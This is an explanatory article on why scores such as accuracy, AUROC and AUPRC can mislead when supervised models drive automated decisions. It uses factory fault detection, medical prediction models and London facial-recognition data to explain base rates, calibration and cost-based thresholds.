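# Why performance scores of supervised models can mislead when the models drive automated systems

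## What do accuracy, AUROC and similar scores measure?

A supervised model is a program that developers fit to examples with known answers, called labels, to predict the answers for new cases. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients are developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and to find tumours in scans. Self-driving cars use them to detect pedestrians in camera images.

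Developers usually judge a supervised model by running it on stored examples whose answers they already know. They summarize the results with a score such as accuracy (the share of correct answers) or AUROC (how well the model ranks cases). During this offline evaluation the model's output affects nothing, whereas in use it may set off an alarm for a nurse or make a car brake. Some models with good scores have performed badly, sometimes dangerously, once a system acted on their output, and some with modest scores have proved useful.

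### Training and the held-out test

Training starts from pairs of an input, such as an image, and its label. The training procedure changes the program's adjustable numbers little by little so that its outputs come closer to the labels. The Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957, already worked this way. It multiplied each pixel of a 20-by-20-pixel picture by a coefficient, added up the results and sorted the picture into one of two classes depending on whether the sum was positive. After each mistake on a training picture, it adjusted the coefficients. Today's neural networks have far more coefficients, but their developers still train them with a method of the same family, as Hardt and Recht explain in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

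A model that has memorised its training data can score perfectly on it and still guess at random on new data, an extreme case described in the online textbook mlr3book. Developers therefore set some labelled examples aside before training and score the model only on those. In an early example from around 1960, Bill Highleyman of Bell Labs mailed Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs a set of punch cards holding handwritten characters from 50 writers. Bledsoe trained his program on the characters from 40 writers and tested it on those from the other 10. Hardt and Recht think this may have been the first split of this kind. The program got about 60% of the test characters wrong.

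A single split can give a high or low score by chance, so many developers rotate the examples through several splits and average the results, a procedure called cross-validation. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, ran five splits on a data set of 569 breast tumours. Their model found 94.8% of the malignant tumours on average, but 92.9% in one split.

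What entitles anyone to go from held-out examples to future cases? Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the reasoning. The test yields an *empirical error*, the average error on the held-out examples. Developers want to know the *expected error*, the average over an unlimited supply of new cases from the same source. For a model $f$, with $n$ test inputs $x_i$, labels $y_i$ and a penalty $\ell$ for each wrong prediction, these are

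$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(X), Y\big)\big].$$

The empirical error is a sound estimate of the expected error if there are enough test examples, they are independent of the model, and they are independent draws from one fixed distribution ("i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). Applying the estimate to a model in use also requires assuming that future cases come from the same distribution.

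Keeping a test set independent of the model takes more than excluding the test examples from training. Each time a team looks at its test score and then revises the model, the revised model depends a little on the test set. Popular test sets go through tens of thousands of evaluations, according to Hardt and Recht.

No calculation on the test set can confirm that future cases will resemble the test cases, because that is a claim about data outside the set. MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits, shows why the source of the examples matters. In the original data, the training digits came from employees of the American Census Bureau and the test digits from high school students. MNIST mixes the two groups and splits the mixture into new training and test sets, so that both sets represent the same population. An MNIST score therefore estimates the error on more digits from that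 mixture of employees and students. A bank that wants to read pensioners' cheques must also assume that pensioners write much as those two groups did.

### Four outcomes and the scores built from them

Suppose a factory uses a model to detect faults in its machines from their vibrations. The model either flags a machine or doesn't, and the machine either has a fault or doesn't, so each inspection has four possible outcomes: a hit (true positive, TP), a miss (false negative, FN), a false alarm (false positive, FP) or a correct pass (true negative, TN).

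Suppose the factory runs 10,000 inspections and 100 of them involve a real fault. The model flags 90% of the faults and 5% of the machines without faults.

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 hits | 495 false alarms | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 misses | 9,405 correct passes | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The usual scores are fractions of these counts.

| Score | Formula | In the factory |
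|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 9,495 / 10,000 = 94.95% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 9,405 / 9,900 = 95% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 585 = 15.4% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 180 / 685 = 26.3% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, an average that is low when either is low. Correct passes do not affect it.

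So the model is right in almost 95% of inspections but wrong in about 85% of the cases it flags. Accuracy is the share of all 10,000 inspections that the model classifies correctly, while PPV is the share of the 585 flagged cases that are real faults. The gap is this wide because the base rate of faults is only 1%.

The score a person needs depends on what they already know. A mechanic deciding whether to open up a flagged machine needs the PPV, 15.4%, because it is the share of flagged machines that really have a fault. Sensitivity is the share of faulty machines that the model flags, and at the time of inspection nobody knows which machines are faulty.

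Real counts can reverse the order in which two models appear. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, worked through the results of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The data covered 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. With a flag on every woman whose estimated probability was at least 10%, there were 414 hits, 20 misses, 164 false alarms and 296 correct passes. That is an accuracy of 79%, far below the 95% of the imaginary factory model. Yet ADNEX's PPV was 72%. Anyone who chose between the two by accuracy would pick the model whose flags are mostly wrong. (The comparison is unfair to the factory model, of course, since nearly half of these women had the condition. But accuracy on its own gives no hint of that.)

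### Thresholds, the ROC curve and AUROC

Most models give each case a number, often between 0 and 1, instead of a yes or no. Higher numbers mean the case looks more like an event. People also call this number a score, but it describes one case and does not measure how good the model is. Somebody then chooses a threshold, and the system flags every case above it. With a lower threshold, the system flags more cases, so it catches more events but also raises more false alarms. Every entry in the two factory tables depends on the chosen threshold, so the same model would have different tables with another threshold.

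The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold. In a small example, a model gives three faulty machines scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four sound ones scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

With the threshold above 0.9, the system flags nothing, and the curve starts in the bottom left corner. At 0.9 the system catches one of the three faulty machines, so the curve rises by a third. At 0.7 it wrongly flags one of the four sound machines, so the curve moves right by a quarter. At 0.6 and 0.4 it catches the other two faulty machines, and the curve reaches the top edge. Lowering the threshold further flags the three remaining sound machines, which moves the curve along that edge to the top right corner, where the system flags everything. A perfect model's curve would go straight up the left side before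 moving right. Random guessing gives the diagonal on average.

AUROC is the area under this curve. Here it consists of a strip 1/4 wide and 1/3 high plus a block 3/4 wide and 1 high, which makes 10/12, or about 0.83. There are also 12 ways to pair a faulty machine with a sound one, and the faulty machine has the higher score in 10 of them. The area always equals this fraction of pairs, with ties counted as half, so AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect ranking, and ADNEX reached 0.91.

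AUROC depends only on the order of the cases, so it can stay high even when the predicted probabilities become useless. Van Calster and colleagues consider dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The AUROC would still be 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would get an estimate below 1% and advice against the more extensive operation.

AUROC also summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that no one would use. Hardt and Recht draw two ROC curves with the same area under them, then require a false-positive rate below 10%. Under that limit, one model can reach a sensitivity of 80% and the other only 50%. In a factory with 100 faults, the second model would miss 30 more than the first, even though their AUROCs are identical.

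Researchers disagree about whether AUROC itself is misleading. Liu and colleagues say it can be deceptive when events are very rare, because even a large number of false alarms is a small fraction of a huge number of non-events. (The 495 false alarms in the factory give a false-positive rate of just 5%.) Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling AUROC misleading, because it correctly measures ranking at any base rate. They seem right about the statistic, but they concede the practical point that no value of AUROC is high enough to make a model "useful". AUROC may be popular partly because it doesn't require a threshold, which anyone building an alarm has to pick. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), machine learning researchers turned to ranking measures as their attention moved from deployment to comparing new architectures, where it is convenient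 not to have to pick a threshold.

### Calibration and errors in numerical predictions

A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in five of the machines with a predicted fault risk of 20% should have a fault. A model can rank machines well by risk and still be poorly calibrated.

ADNEX is an example, since the women in the study had 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of its predicted probabilities. Good accuracy does not guarantee calibration either. Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of model on a data set of cars sorted into four classes. A decision tree, which is a chain of simple yes/no rules, was right 91.7% of the time, and a random forest, which combines many such trees, was right 90.4% of the time. They also scored both models by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes far more than less confident ones.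 Lower is better, and the forest scored 0.34 while the tree scored 3.00. When the tree was wrong, it gave the wrong class a probability close to 100%. Someone choosing between the two models by accuracy would pick the tree, and a system built to act unchecked whenever its model is almost certain would then act on the tree's mistakes.

Some models predict a quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead, so their predictions can't be counted as hits or misses. The usual measures for these models are the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors, and the mean squared error, which is the average of their squares. (Many papers report the square root of the mean squared error because it is in the original units.) Squaring gives large errors more weight. If four distance estimates are each off by 1 metre, both measures equal 1. If three estimates are perfect and the fourth is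 off by 4 metres, the mean absolute error is still 1, but the mean squared error is 4. Neither measure distinguishes overestimates from underestimates, although overestimating the distance may make a car brake too late, while underestimating it only makes the car brake early.

### What the system does with the output

A score alone is not enough to conclude that a system is safe. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a measurement supports a larger claim only together with assumptions that connect the two. For example, they argue that policymakers may use a benchmark score to choose a weather forecasting model only if the score reflects the consequences of the decisions that people will base on the forecasts. Van Calster and colleagues likewise consider it a mistake to conclude that a medical model can aid decisions because it has good ranking and calibration.

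For the factory, the first missing premise is how closely the model is tied to action. The factory might show the predicted fault risk on a screen, where a mechanic weighs it against what she knows of the machine's history. It might sound an alarm whenever the risk crosses a threshold, which determines when she goes to look but leaves her to decide what to do. Or it might connect the model to the power switch, so that a flagged machine shuts down automatically. The model and all its scores are the same in each arrangement, but the effects of its errors differ. The 495 false alarms are distracting numbers if the model only informs the mechanic, wasted walks if it triggers an alarm, and stoppages if the shutdown is automatic. A mechanic who still makes her rounds may find the 10 missed faults herself, but probably nobody will find them if the factory gave up the rounds when it bought the model.

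Even among factories with automatic shutdown, the same model can be safe in one and dangerous in another, because they may use different thresholds or shut down different equipment. A factory can't determine from a model's AUROC where to set the threshold, and a bad threshold can lead to poor shutdown decisions even if the model ranks cases well. The harm from a needless shutdown also depends on what is stopped. Stopping a conveyor belt reduces output somewhat, whereas stopping the pump that cools a furnace may do more damage than the fault would have done.

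These scores also don't account for timing unless the people who labelled the data wrote a deadline into the definition of a hit. Without one, a flag two days before a bearing seizes and a flag two seconds before it both count as hits, although only the earlier flag leaves time for a repair.

The system also needs a fallback for cases the model cannot handle. Evaluators can partly describe one by letting the model abstain, which makes sense where a wrong decision is much worse than a deferred one. *LxCIM* (2025), a paper on performance measures, describes curves that plot accuracy against the share of cases the model decides. The factory could use such a curve to see how much accuracy it would gain by handing the hardest tenth of its inspections to a mechanic. It would still have to check its staff rota to see whether a mechanic is on duty at night to take them.

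## Why can an accurate detector be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm?

Most of the imaginary factory's alarms are false because fault-free machines outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1. Any detector of rare events has the same problem, and a short formula gives the size of the effect.

### From sensitivity and specificity to PPV

Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $Se$ for sensitivity and $Sp$ for specificity. Out of $N$ cases, $\pi N$ are events, and the model flags a share $Se$ of them. The other $(1-\pi)N$ cases are non-events, and the model flags a share $1-Sp$ of those. Dividing the flagged events by all the flags gives the PPV, and $N$ cancels out:

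$$\text{PPV} = \frac{Se\,\pi}{Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)}.$$

Bayes' rule converts the probability of a flag given a fault (sensitivity) into the probability of a fault given a flag (positive predictive value, or PPV). These two probabilities are easy to confuse.

Now suppose three factories install the same detector, and each runs 100,000 inspections.

| Base rate | Faults | Hits | False alarms | PPV | Accuracy |
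|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% | 92.5% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% | 94.95% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 95.0% |

Accuracy rises slightly as faults get rarer, while PPV collapses.

The sum is easier to do with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of a fault by $Se/(1-Sp)$, which is 0.90/0.05 = 18 for this detector. If the odds were 1 to 1 before the inspection, a flag makes them 18 to 1. If they were 1 to 999, a flag makes them 18 to 999, so the machine is still probably sound. The flag is informative even then, since it raises the probability of a fault from 0.1% to 1.8%. (Whether that is enough to justify stopping a machine depends on the costs of the two kinds of error.)

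How specific would the detector have to be for half its alarms to be real at a base rate of 0.1%? Hits would have to equal false alarms, so $Se\,\pi = (1-Sp)(1-\pi)$, which gives

$$1-Sp = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.999} \approx 0.0009, \qquad Sp \approx 99.91\%.$$

The detector could wrongly flag only one sound machine in about 1,100, instead of one in 20. Better sensitivity would hardly help. A detector that caught every fault but kept its specificity of 95% would have a PPV of 2%.

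### The detector that never raises an alarm

A detector that never flags anything is right about every sound machine and wrong about every faulty one. At a base rate of 1%, its accuracy is 99%, which is four percentage points higher than the working detector's. At a base rate of 0.1%, its accuracy is 99.9%. When events are rare, a useless detector can therefore have a higher accuracy than a useful one, which is known as the accuracy paradox.

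*Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* (Chen, Huang and Hou, 2026), a review of models that read recordings of the heart's electrical activity, includes a model for detecting a weakly pumping left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber). The model had an accuracy of 97.0% and a specificity of 97.4%, but its sensitivity was 26.9%, meaning it missed nearly three quarters of the people with the condition. These three figures are consistent only if roughly 0.6% of the people tested had the condition, so a program that labelled everybody healthy would have had an accuracy of about 99.4%. The figures also imply that only about one in twenty of the model's alarms was correct.

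A low base rate reduces PPV much less when specificity is high enough. Chen and colleagues also list a model for detecting STEMI, a severe type of heart attack. Its sensitivity of 89.5% is almost the same as that of the factory's detector, and its other figures imply a similar base rate of about 1%. But its specificity was 99.9%, compared with 95% for the factory's detector, and its PPV was 89.5%, compared with 15.4%.

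### Test sets with extra events

At a base rate of 0.1%, a factory would need about 100,000 inspections to collect 100 faults. Developers can save a lot of time by building an enriched test set, which has a much higher share of events than occurs in use. They might take 1,000 stored recordings of faulty machines and 1,000 of machines without faults. The detector's PPV on that set would be 94.7%. That figure is correct for the test set, but in a factory where one machine in 1,000 has a fault, 98% of the alarms would be false.

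Sensitivity and specificity don't have this problem, because each is a share within one class. Adding more faulty machines to the test set makes the estimate of sensitivity more precise without pushing it up or down. So anyone who knows the real base rate can calculate the expected PPV from the sensitivity and specificity measured in an enriched test. This works only if the faulty and sound machines in the test resemble those in use. If the developers picked clear-cut examples of both, the measured specificity will also be too high, and the calculated PPV will still be too high as a result.

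A test set can also contain many events because of where its cases come from. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, had a PPV of 72%, a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 64% among women of whom nearly half had a malignant tumour. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its PPV would be below 3% in a screening programme where 1% of women had a malignant tumour. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on the kind of patient it is meant for, so their 72% applies to such patients but not to a population with a different base rate.

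### Collision warnings and intrusion detection

In *Alarm effectiveness in driver-centred collision-warning systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) analysed devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. They combined Bayes' rule with signal detection theory, which describes how moving a threshold trades misses against false alarms. They concluded that even a very sensitive device can give mostly false warnings because collisions are so rare. They therefore wanted designers to consider the probability that a warning is true when setting the threshold.

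Suppose one in 10,000 of the situations a device assesses would end in a crash, and the device has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its warnings that are correct, would be about 1%. A driver would get roughly a hundred false warnings for every real one, and might well have stopped braking in response by the time a real one came.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same reasoning to programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a site with a few dozen workstations that produces a million log records a day. Two attacks a day leave ten records each, so the base rate is 20 in a million. If the program flags all 20 and also flags one in 1,000 harmless records, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day and its PPV is 2%. Reaching a PPV of 66% would require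 a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, even with perfect sensitivity. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits intrusion detection more than the ability to recognise attacks does.

These numbers depend on the unit he chose to count. If the program grouped the day's records into 1,000 sessions and judged each session as a whole, two attacks would make the base rate 0.2%, a hundred times higher. The unit also matters a lot when police forces report how often their facial recognition is wrong.

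### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) films crowds and uses software to compare each passing face with a watchlist, which in 2026 usually held 17,000 to 19,000 people. When the similarity passes a threshold, the software alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person. The Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) summarizes the force's latest annual report, for September 2024 to September 2025. The cameras scanned more than three million faces that year. The deployments led to 962 arrests, and the software wrongly flagged ten people. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes.

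Wanted people are rare in a crowd. The 962 arrests amount to about one per 3,000 faces. A detector with the factory's specificity of 95% would have flagged about 150,000 people who were not on the list. The Met had ten false alerts, or one per 300,000 faces, about a hundredth of the arrest rate. If each arrest came from its own correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts, and at most about 1% of them were false. Most alerts can therefore be correct even when wanted people are very rare, if the false-positive rate is low enough.

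However, the 0.0003% is a rate per face, which would look small even if most alerts were false. The College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, defines the false alert rate as a share of everyone who passes the cameras and suggests that it should normally be 0.1% or less. A force could meet that limit with a system whose alerts are usually wrong. At 0.1%, the Met would have had about 3,000 false alerts in the year, three for every arrest.

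The Met's early facial recognition trials came close to this. Two academics, Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray, had access to six trials held between June 2018 and February 2019. They could say with "absolute confidence" that 8 of the 42 matches were correct, Good Morning America reported, though the other 34 were not necessarily all wrong. Measured against all the faces scanned, the error rate in the same trials was only 0.1%, according to Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*.

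The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment separately, so readers can calculate false alerts as a share of scans or of alerts. In January 2026 the force scanned about 307,000 faces in 21 deployments and got 200 alerts, two of them confirmed as false. One of the two came in Croydon on 9 January, when the system scanned 7,720 people and raised nine alerts. The log gives that day's false alert rate as 0.01%, which is a share of scans, although one of the nine alerts was false.

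The British Transport Police had a much worse result with an equally low rate of false alerts per face. In a six-month trial, they scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations and got a single alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

| Deployments | False alerts per face scanned | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|
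| Met trials, 2018–19 | 0.1% | up to 81% (34 of 42 unconfirmed) |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | 0.0003% | at most about 1% |
| Met, January 2026 | 0.0007% | 1% (2 of 200) |
| Met, Croydon, 9 January 2026 | 0.01% | 11% (1 of 9) |
| British Transport Police, 2026 | 0.0002% | 100% (1 of 1) |

The last two rows are based on very few alerts, so they are poor estimates of the systems' long-term performance. From January to August 2026, the Met's log has 13 confirmed false alerts out of roughly 2,400 alerts, or about half a per cent. The rail trial had the lowest false-alert rate per face in the table, but it produced no correct alerts. Neither the rate per alert nor the rate per face counts the wanted people the system missed, so neither measures sensitivity.

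The PPV also depends on what counts as a real event. Watchlists include people whom officers only want to check, such as sex offenders under court restrictions. Of the 200 alerts in January 2026, 112 led to an arrest. The PPV was therefore about 99% if a real event meant finding someone on the watchlist, but 56% if it meant finding someone whom the police then arrested. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that the campaign group Big Brother Watch responded to the annual report by complaining that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest.

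The group also complained that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the annual report were black, which it called "disturbing". The Met answered that ten is a very small sample and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. How surprising the imbalance is depends on the racial mix of the people who walked past the cameras. If half of them were black and the software treated everyone alike, chance would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time. If 30% were black, it would do so about 0.2% of the time.

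Small numbers also weaken the Met's own claims. The force has cited a National Physical Laboratory test as evidence that its software shows no significant bias at the thresholds it uses. Fussey objected that this conclusion rests on seven false matches, as Biometric Update reported. His objection is reasonable, because a test with so few errors could easily miss a large difference between groups. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the software is fair. Ten false alerts are likewise too few to measure the size of any bias.

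### AUROC or the precision-recall curve?

AUROC does not change with the base rate, so it does not indicate how many alarms will be false. For rare events, many researchers therefore prefer the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV (precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every threshold. The area under this curve (AUPRC) is usually calculated by lowering the threshold past each event in turn and averaging the PPVs recorded at each step.

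In the earlier example of seven machines, the faulty ones had scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the sound ones had 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The PPV is 1 when the threshold reaches the first faulty machine, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third, so AUPRC is 0.81. If there were ten sound machines at each of those scores instead of one, AUROC would stay at 0.83, because the same share of pairs would be in the right order. The three PPVs would become 1, 2/12 and 3/13, and AUPRC would fall to 0.47.

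Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, argue from clinical data that AUROC is not enough. They used the records of 17,018 patients admitted to Brazilian hospitals with COVID-19. One model predicted which patients would need dialysis (9.5% did) and another which would die (18% did). The dialysis model had an AUROC of 0.928, but when it flagged every patient with a predicted risk of at least 50%, only 54% of its flags were right, and it missed nearly two thirds of the patients who needed dialysis. One of the changes they made to the mix of cases in the training data cut the mortality model's F1 from 0.721 to 0.345 and its AUROC from 0.945 to 0.809, a drop in AUROC that they call modest. They recommend reporting PPV and sensitivity for the rare outcome and use precision-recall curves to show how the two trade off.

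That recommendation is sound, but some of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The dialysis model missed so many patients largely because of the 50% threshold. At a threshold of 20%, it found 70% of the patients with a PPV of 45%, and its AUROC was practically the same. Like AUROC, AUPRC summarizes performance over all thresholds, so it would not have shown that 50% was a poor threshold. The drop in AUROC from 0.945 to 0.809 is large, since the share of wrongly ordered pairs more than triples, from 5.5% to 19.1%.

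Random guessing gives a flat line at the base rate on a precision-recall plot, which is 9.5% for the dialysis model. The model did far better than that, with a PPV of 40% when it found 84% of the dialysis patients. Ventura and colleagues also describe its curve as close to random because it approaches the diagonal, but the diagonal doesn't represent random guessing on this plot.

McDermott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common claim that AUPRC is the better measure for comparing models when events are rare. Their argument starts from a way of writing the two areas side by side. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly chosen event, $\text{FPR}(t)$ the false-positive rate with the threshold at $t$, and $F(t)$ the share of all cases flagged there. Then

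$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right].$$

The important difference is that AUPRC divides by $F(t)$. Few cases score above a high threshold, so $F(t)$ is small there, and dividing by it gives extra weight to mistakes among the highest scores. AUROC gives every wrongly ordered pair the same weight.

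Suppose a model ranks 100 patients by risk, and the only two who are deteriorating come second and tenth. Moving either of them up one place, past a healthy patient, raises AUROC from 0.954 to 0.959. But moving the one in second place to first raises AUPRC from 0.35 to 0.60, while moving the one in tenth place to ninth raises it only to 0.36. If a nurse has time to see one patient, only the first move leads her to a patient in need. If she has time for nine, she would see the higher-ranked patient anyway, and only the second move leads her to another patient in need. The number of patients she can see doesn't depend on how rare deterioration is, so rarity alone is no reason to choose AUPRC.

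AUPRC's extra weight on high scores can also disadvantage some groups. Suppose a hospital uses one model for two groups of patients, and the condition is much more common in one of them. Most of the highest scores will usually belong to that group, so correcting mistakes there tends to raise AUPRC more. McDermott and colleagues found in experiments that selecting models by AUPRC can favour the group with more events and widen the gap between groups. A team that picked its model this way could serve patients worst where the condition is rare, which is also where a given sensitivity and specificity produce the lowest PPV.

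## At what score should a system act?

The score at which a system should act depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With a PPV of 15%, the factory's detector causes six or seven stops for every real fault it catches. It is still worth using if a missed fault wrecks a furnace and a false stop wastes ten minutes.

### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a machine has a fault, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false stop and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a missed fault. Correct decisions cost nothing. Stopping the machine is a mistake only if it is sound, so the expected cost of stopping is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Leaving it running is a mistake only if it is faulty, so the expected cost of that is $p\,C_{FN}$. Stopping is cheaper when

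$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

If a miss costs 50 and a false stop costs 1, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The system should then stop many machines that are almost certainly sound. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The base rate does not appear in the rule because $p$ already reflects it. When faults are rarer, fewer machines have a risk above 2%.

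In practice, stopping a faulty machine also has a cost. Suppose every stop costs 1, needed or not, and every faulty machine left running costs 51. Stopping a faulty machine then saves 50 and stopping a sound one wastes 1, so the threshold is still 1/51. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) takes this way of counting costs from A. Angstrom's 1922 paper on weather warnings.

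By the same rule, any threshold implies how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. A threshold of 50% implies that the two are equally bad, and so does choosing a model by its accuracy. Flores and colleagues point out that in criminal sentencing this would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that at two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes/no classifiers used accuracy as a measure.

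For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the usual 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Van Calster and colleagues want such thresholds to be chosen on medical grounds. They warn against the popular shortcut of picking the threshold that maximizes sensitivity plus specificity, because it implicitly sets the threshold at the base rate. In the factory that would be 1%, which is right only if one miss is as bad as 99 false stops.

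Some teams instead set the threshold by how many alarms staff can handle. Yuan, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms*, built models that predict whether any of nine symptoms will get markedly worse in the 30 days after a cancer treatment. The oncologists on the team thought that alarms before 10% of treatments would be manageable. For nausea, that put the threshold at a predicted risk of 22.9%, which implies that a missed deterioration is as bad as 3.4 needless alarms. But with nine symptoms at 10% each, at least one alarm preceded 35.7% of treatments. To get the total down to 10%, the team tried a threshold of 41% for every symptom, which eliminated the nausea alarms. That threshold implies that a miss is only as bad as 1.4 needless alarms, although nausea is no less unpleasant for the patient. The higher threshold can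 still be reasonable when staff can answer only so many alarms, because each needless alarm then takes time from another patient and so does more harm.

### When the predicted probability is wrong

The cost rule requires the true probability, but the system has only the model's estimate. Suppose the model estimates a 1% fault risk for each machine in a group, but 4% of them have a fault. With the threshold at 2%, the system leaves them all running, at an expected cost of 0.04 × 50 = 2.0 per machine. Stopping them would cost 0.96 × 1 = 0.96. The miscalibration roughly doubles the expected cost, and it would not show up in the AUROC.

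The crudest check of calibration divides the number of events by the sum of the predicted probabilities. ADNEX's ratio was 1.23, which is the 23% excess of malignant tumours mentioned earlier. A ratio of 1 can hide errors that cancel out, such as when high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low. The calibration slope detects that pattern. It is below 1 when predictions are too extreme and above 1 when they are not extreme enough. ADNEX's slope was 0.93, so the spread of its predictions was about right, but most of them were too low.

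A calibration plot gives more detail. Evaluators sort the cases into groups by predicted risk, often ten groups of equal size, and plot the observed share of events in each group against the average prediction. The points of a well-calibrated model lie near the diagonal. Many machine learning papers reduce the plot to one number, the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\big|\bar{p}_g - o_g\big|,$$

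where group $g$ has $n_g$ of the $n$ cases, an average prediction of $\bar{p}_g$ and an observed share of events of $o_g$.

Like any average, ECE can mislead. Suppose the factory's model gives 900 machines a risk of 1% when the true share is 4%, and 100 machines a risk of 30% when the true share is 60%. The first group adds 2.7 percentage points to the ECE and the second adds 3.0. The system stops the second group either way, so the error there changes no decisions, but the error in the first group leads to 900 wrong decisions. For a system with one fixed threshold, the predictions only have to fall on the correct side of it.

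One remedy is to move the threshold. If a missed malignancy is nine times as bad as a needless extensive operation, the rule gives a threshold of 10%, but the one that gave the least total harm in the ADNEX data was 6%, as one would expect from a model whose estimates are too low. The other remedy is to correct the probabilities by fitting a simple curve that converts each old estimate into a new one. When Van Calster and colleagues did this for ADNEX, AUROC stayed the same and the calibration plot moved closer to the diagonal, but anyone judging the correction by accuracy would have wrongly rejected it. Accuracy at the 10% threshold got markedly worse because the higher estimates put more women over the threshold, which produced more false alarms.

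Neural networks often give probabilities that are too extreme. According to Liu and colleagues, Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern networks can be highly accurate but badly calibrated and far too confident. Overconfident probabilities can be too close to 0% as well as to 100%. The low ones harm a system that acts when the estimated risk reaches 2%, because it will not act on a true risk of 4% that the network estimates at 1%.

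Calibration varies among the recent medical models for which it has been measured. The average calibration error of the cancer-symptom models was between 1 and 5 percentage points, depending on the symptom, and the largest error was between 2 and 8. Errors of that size may be tolerable around a threshold of 23%, but would make the predictions nearly useless around a threshold of 2%. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies of models that predict delirium (acute confusion) in hospital patients. Of these, 24 reported how well the model ranked patients from the hospitals where it was developed, but only 15 reported calibration. Readers of the other 14 cannot tell whether about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% actually develop delirium.

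### When the model with the higher AUROC is the worse choice

Hardt and Recht's two ROC curves had equal areas but differed greatly at low false-positive rates. The model with the larger area can even cost more to use.

| | Faulty machines (100): red / amber / green | Sound machines (9,900): red / amber / green | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 / 10 / 10 | 396 / 4,554 / 4,950 | 0.882 |
| Model B | 50 / 45 / 5 | 396 / 1,584 / 7,920 | 0.906 |

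When a miss costs 50 and a false stop costs 1, the best policy with model A is to stop only the red machines. This results in 20 misses and 396 false stops, for a total cost of 1,396. With model B, the best policy is to stop both the red and the amber machines, which results in 5 misses and 1,980 false stops, for a total cost of 2,230. The total cost is therefore 60% higher with model B, even though model B has the higher AUROC.

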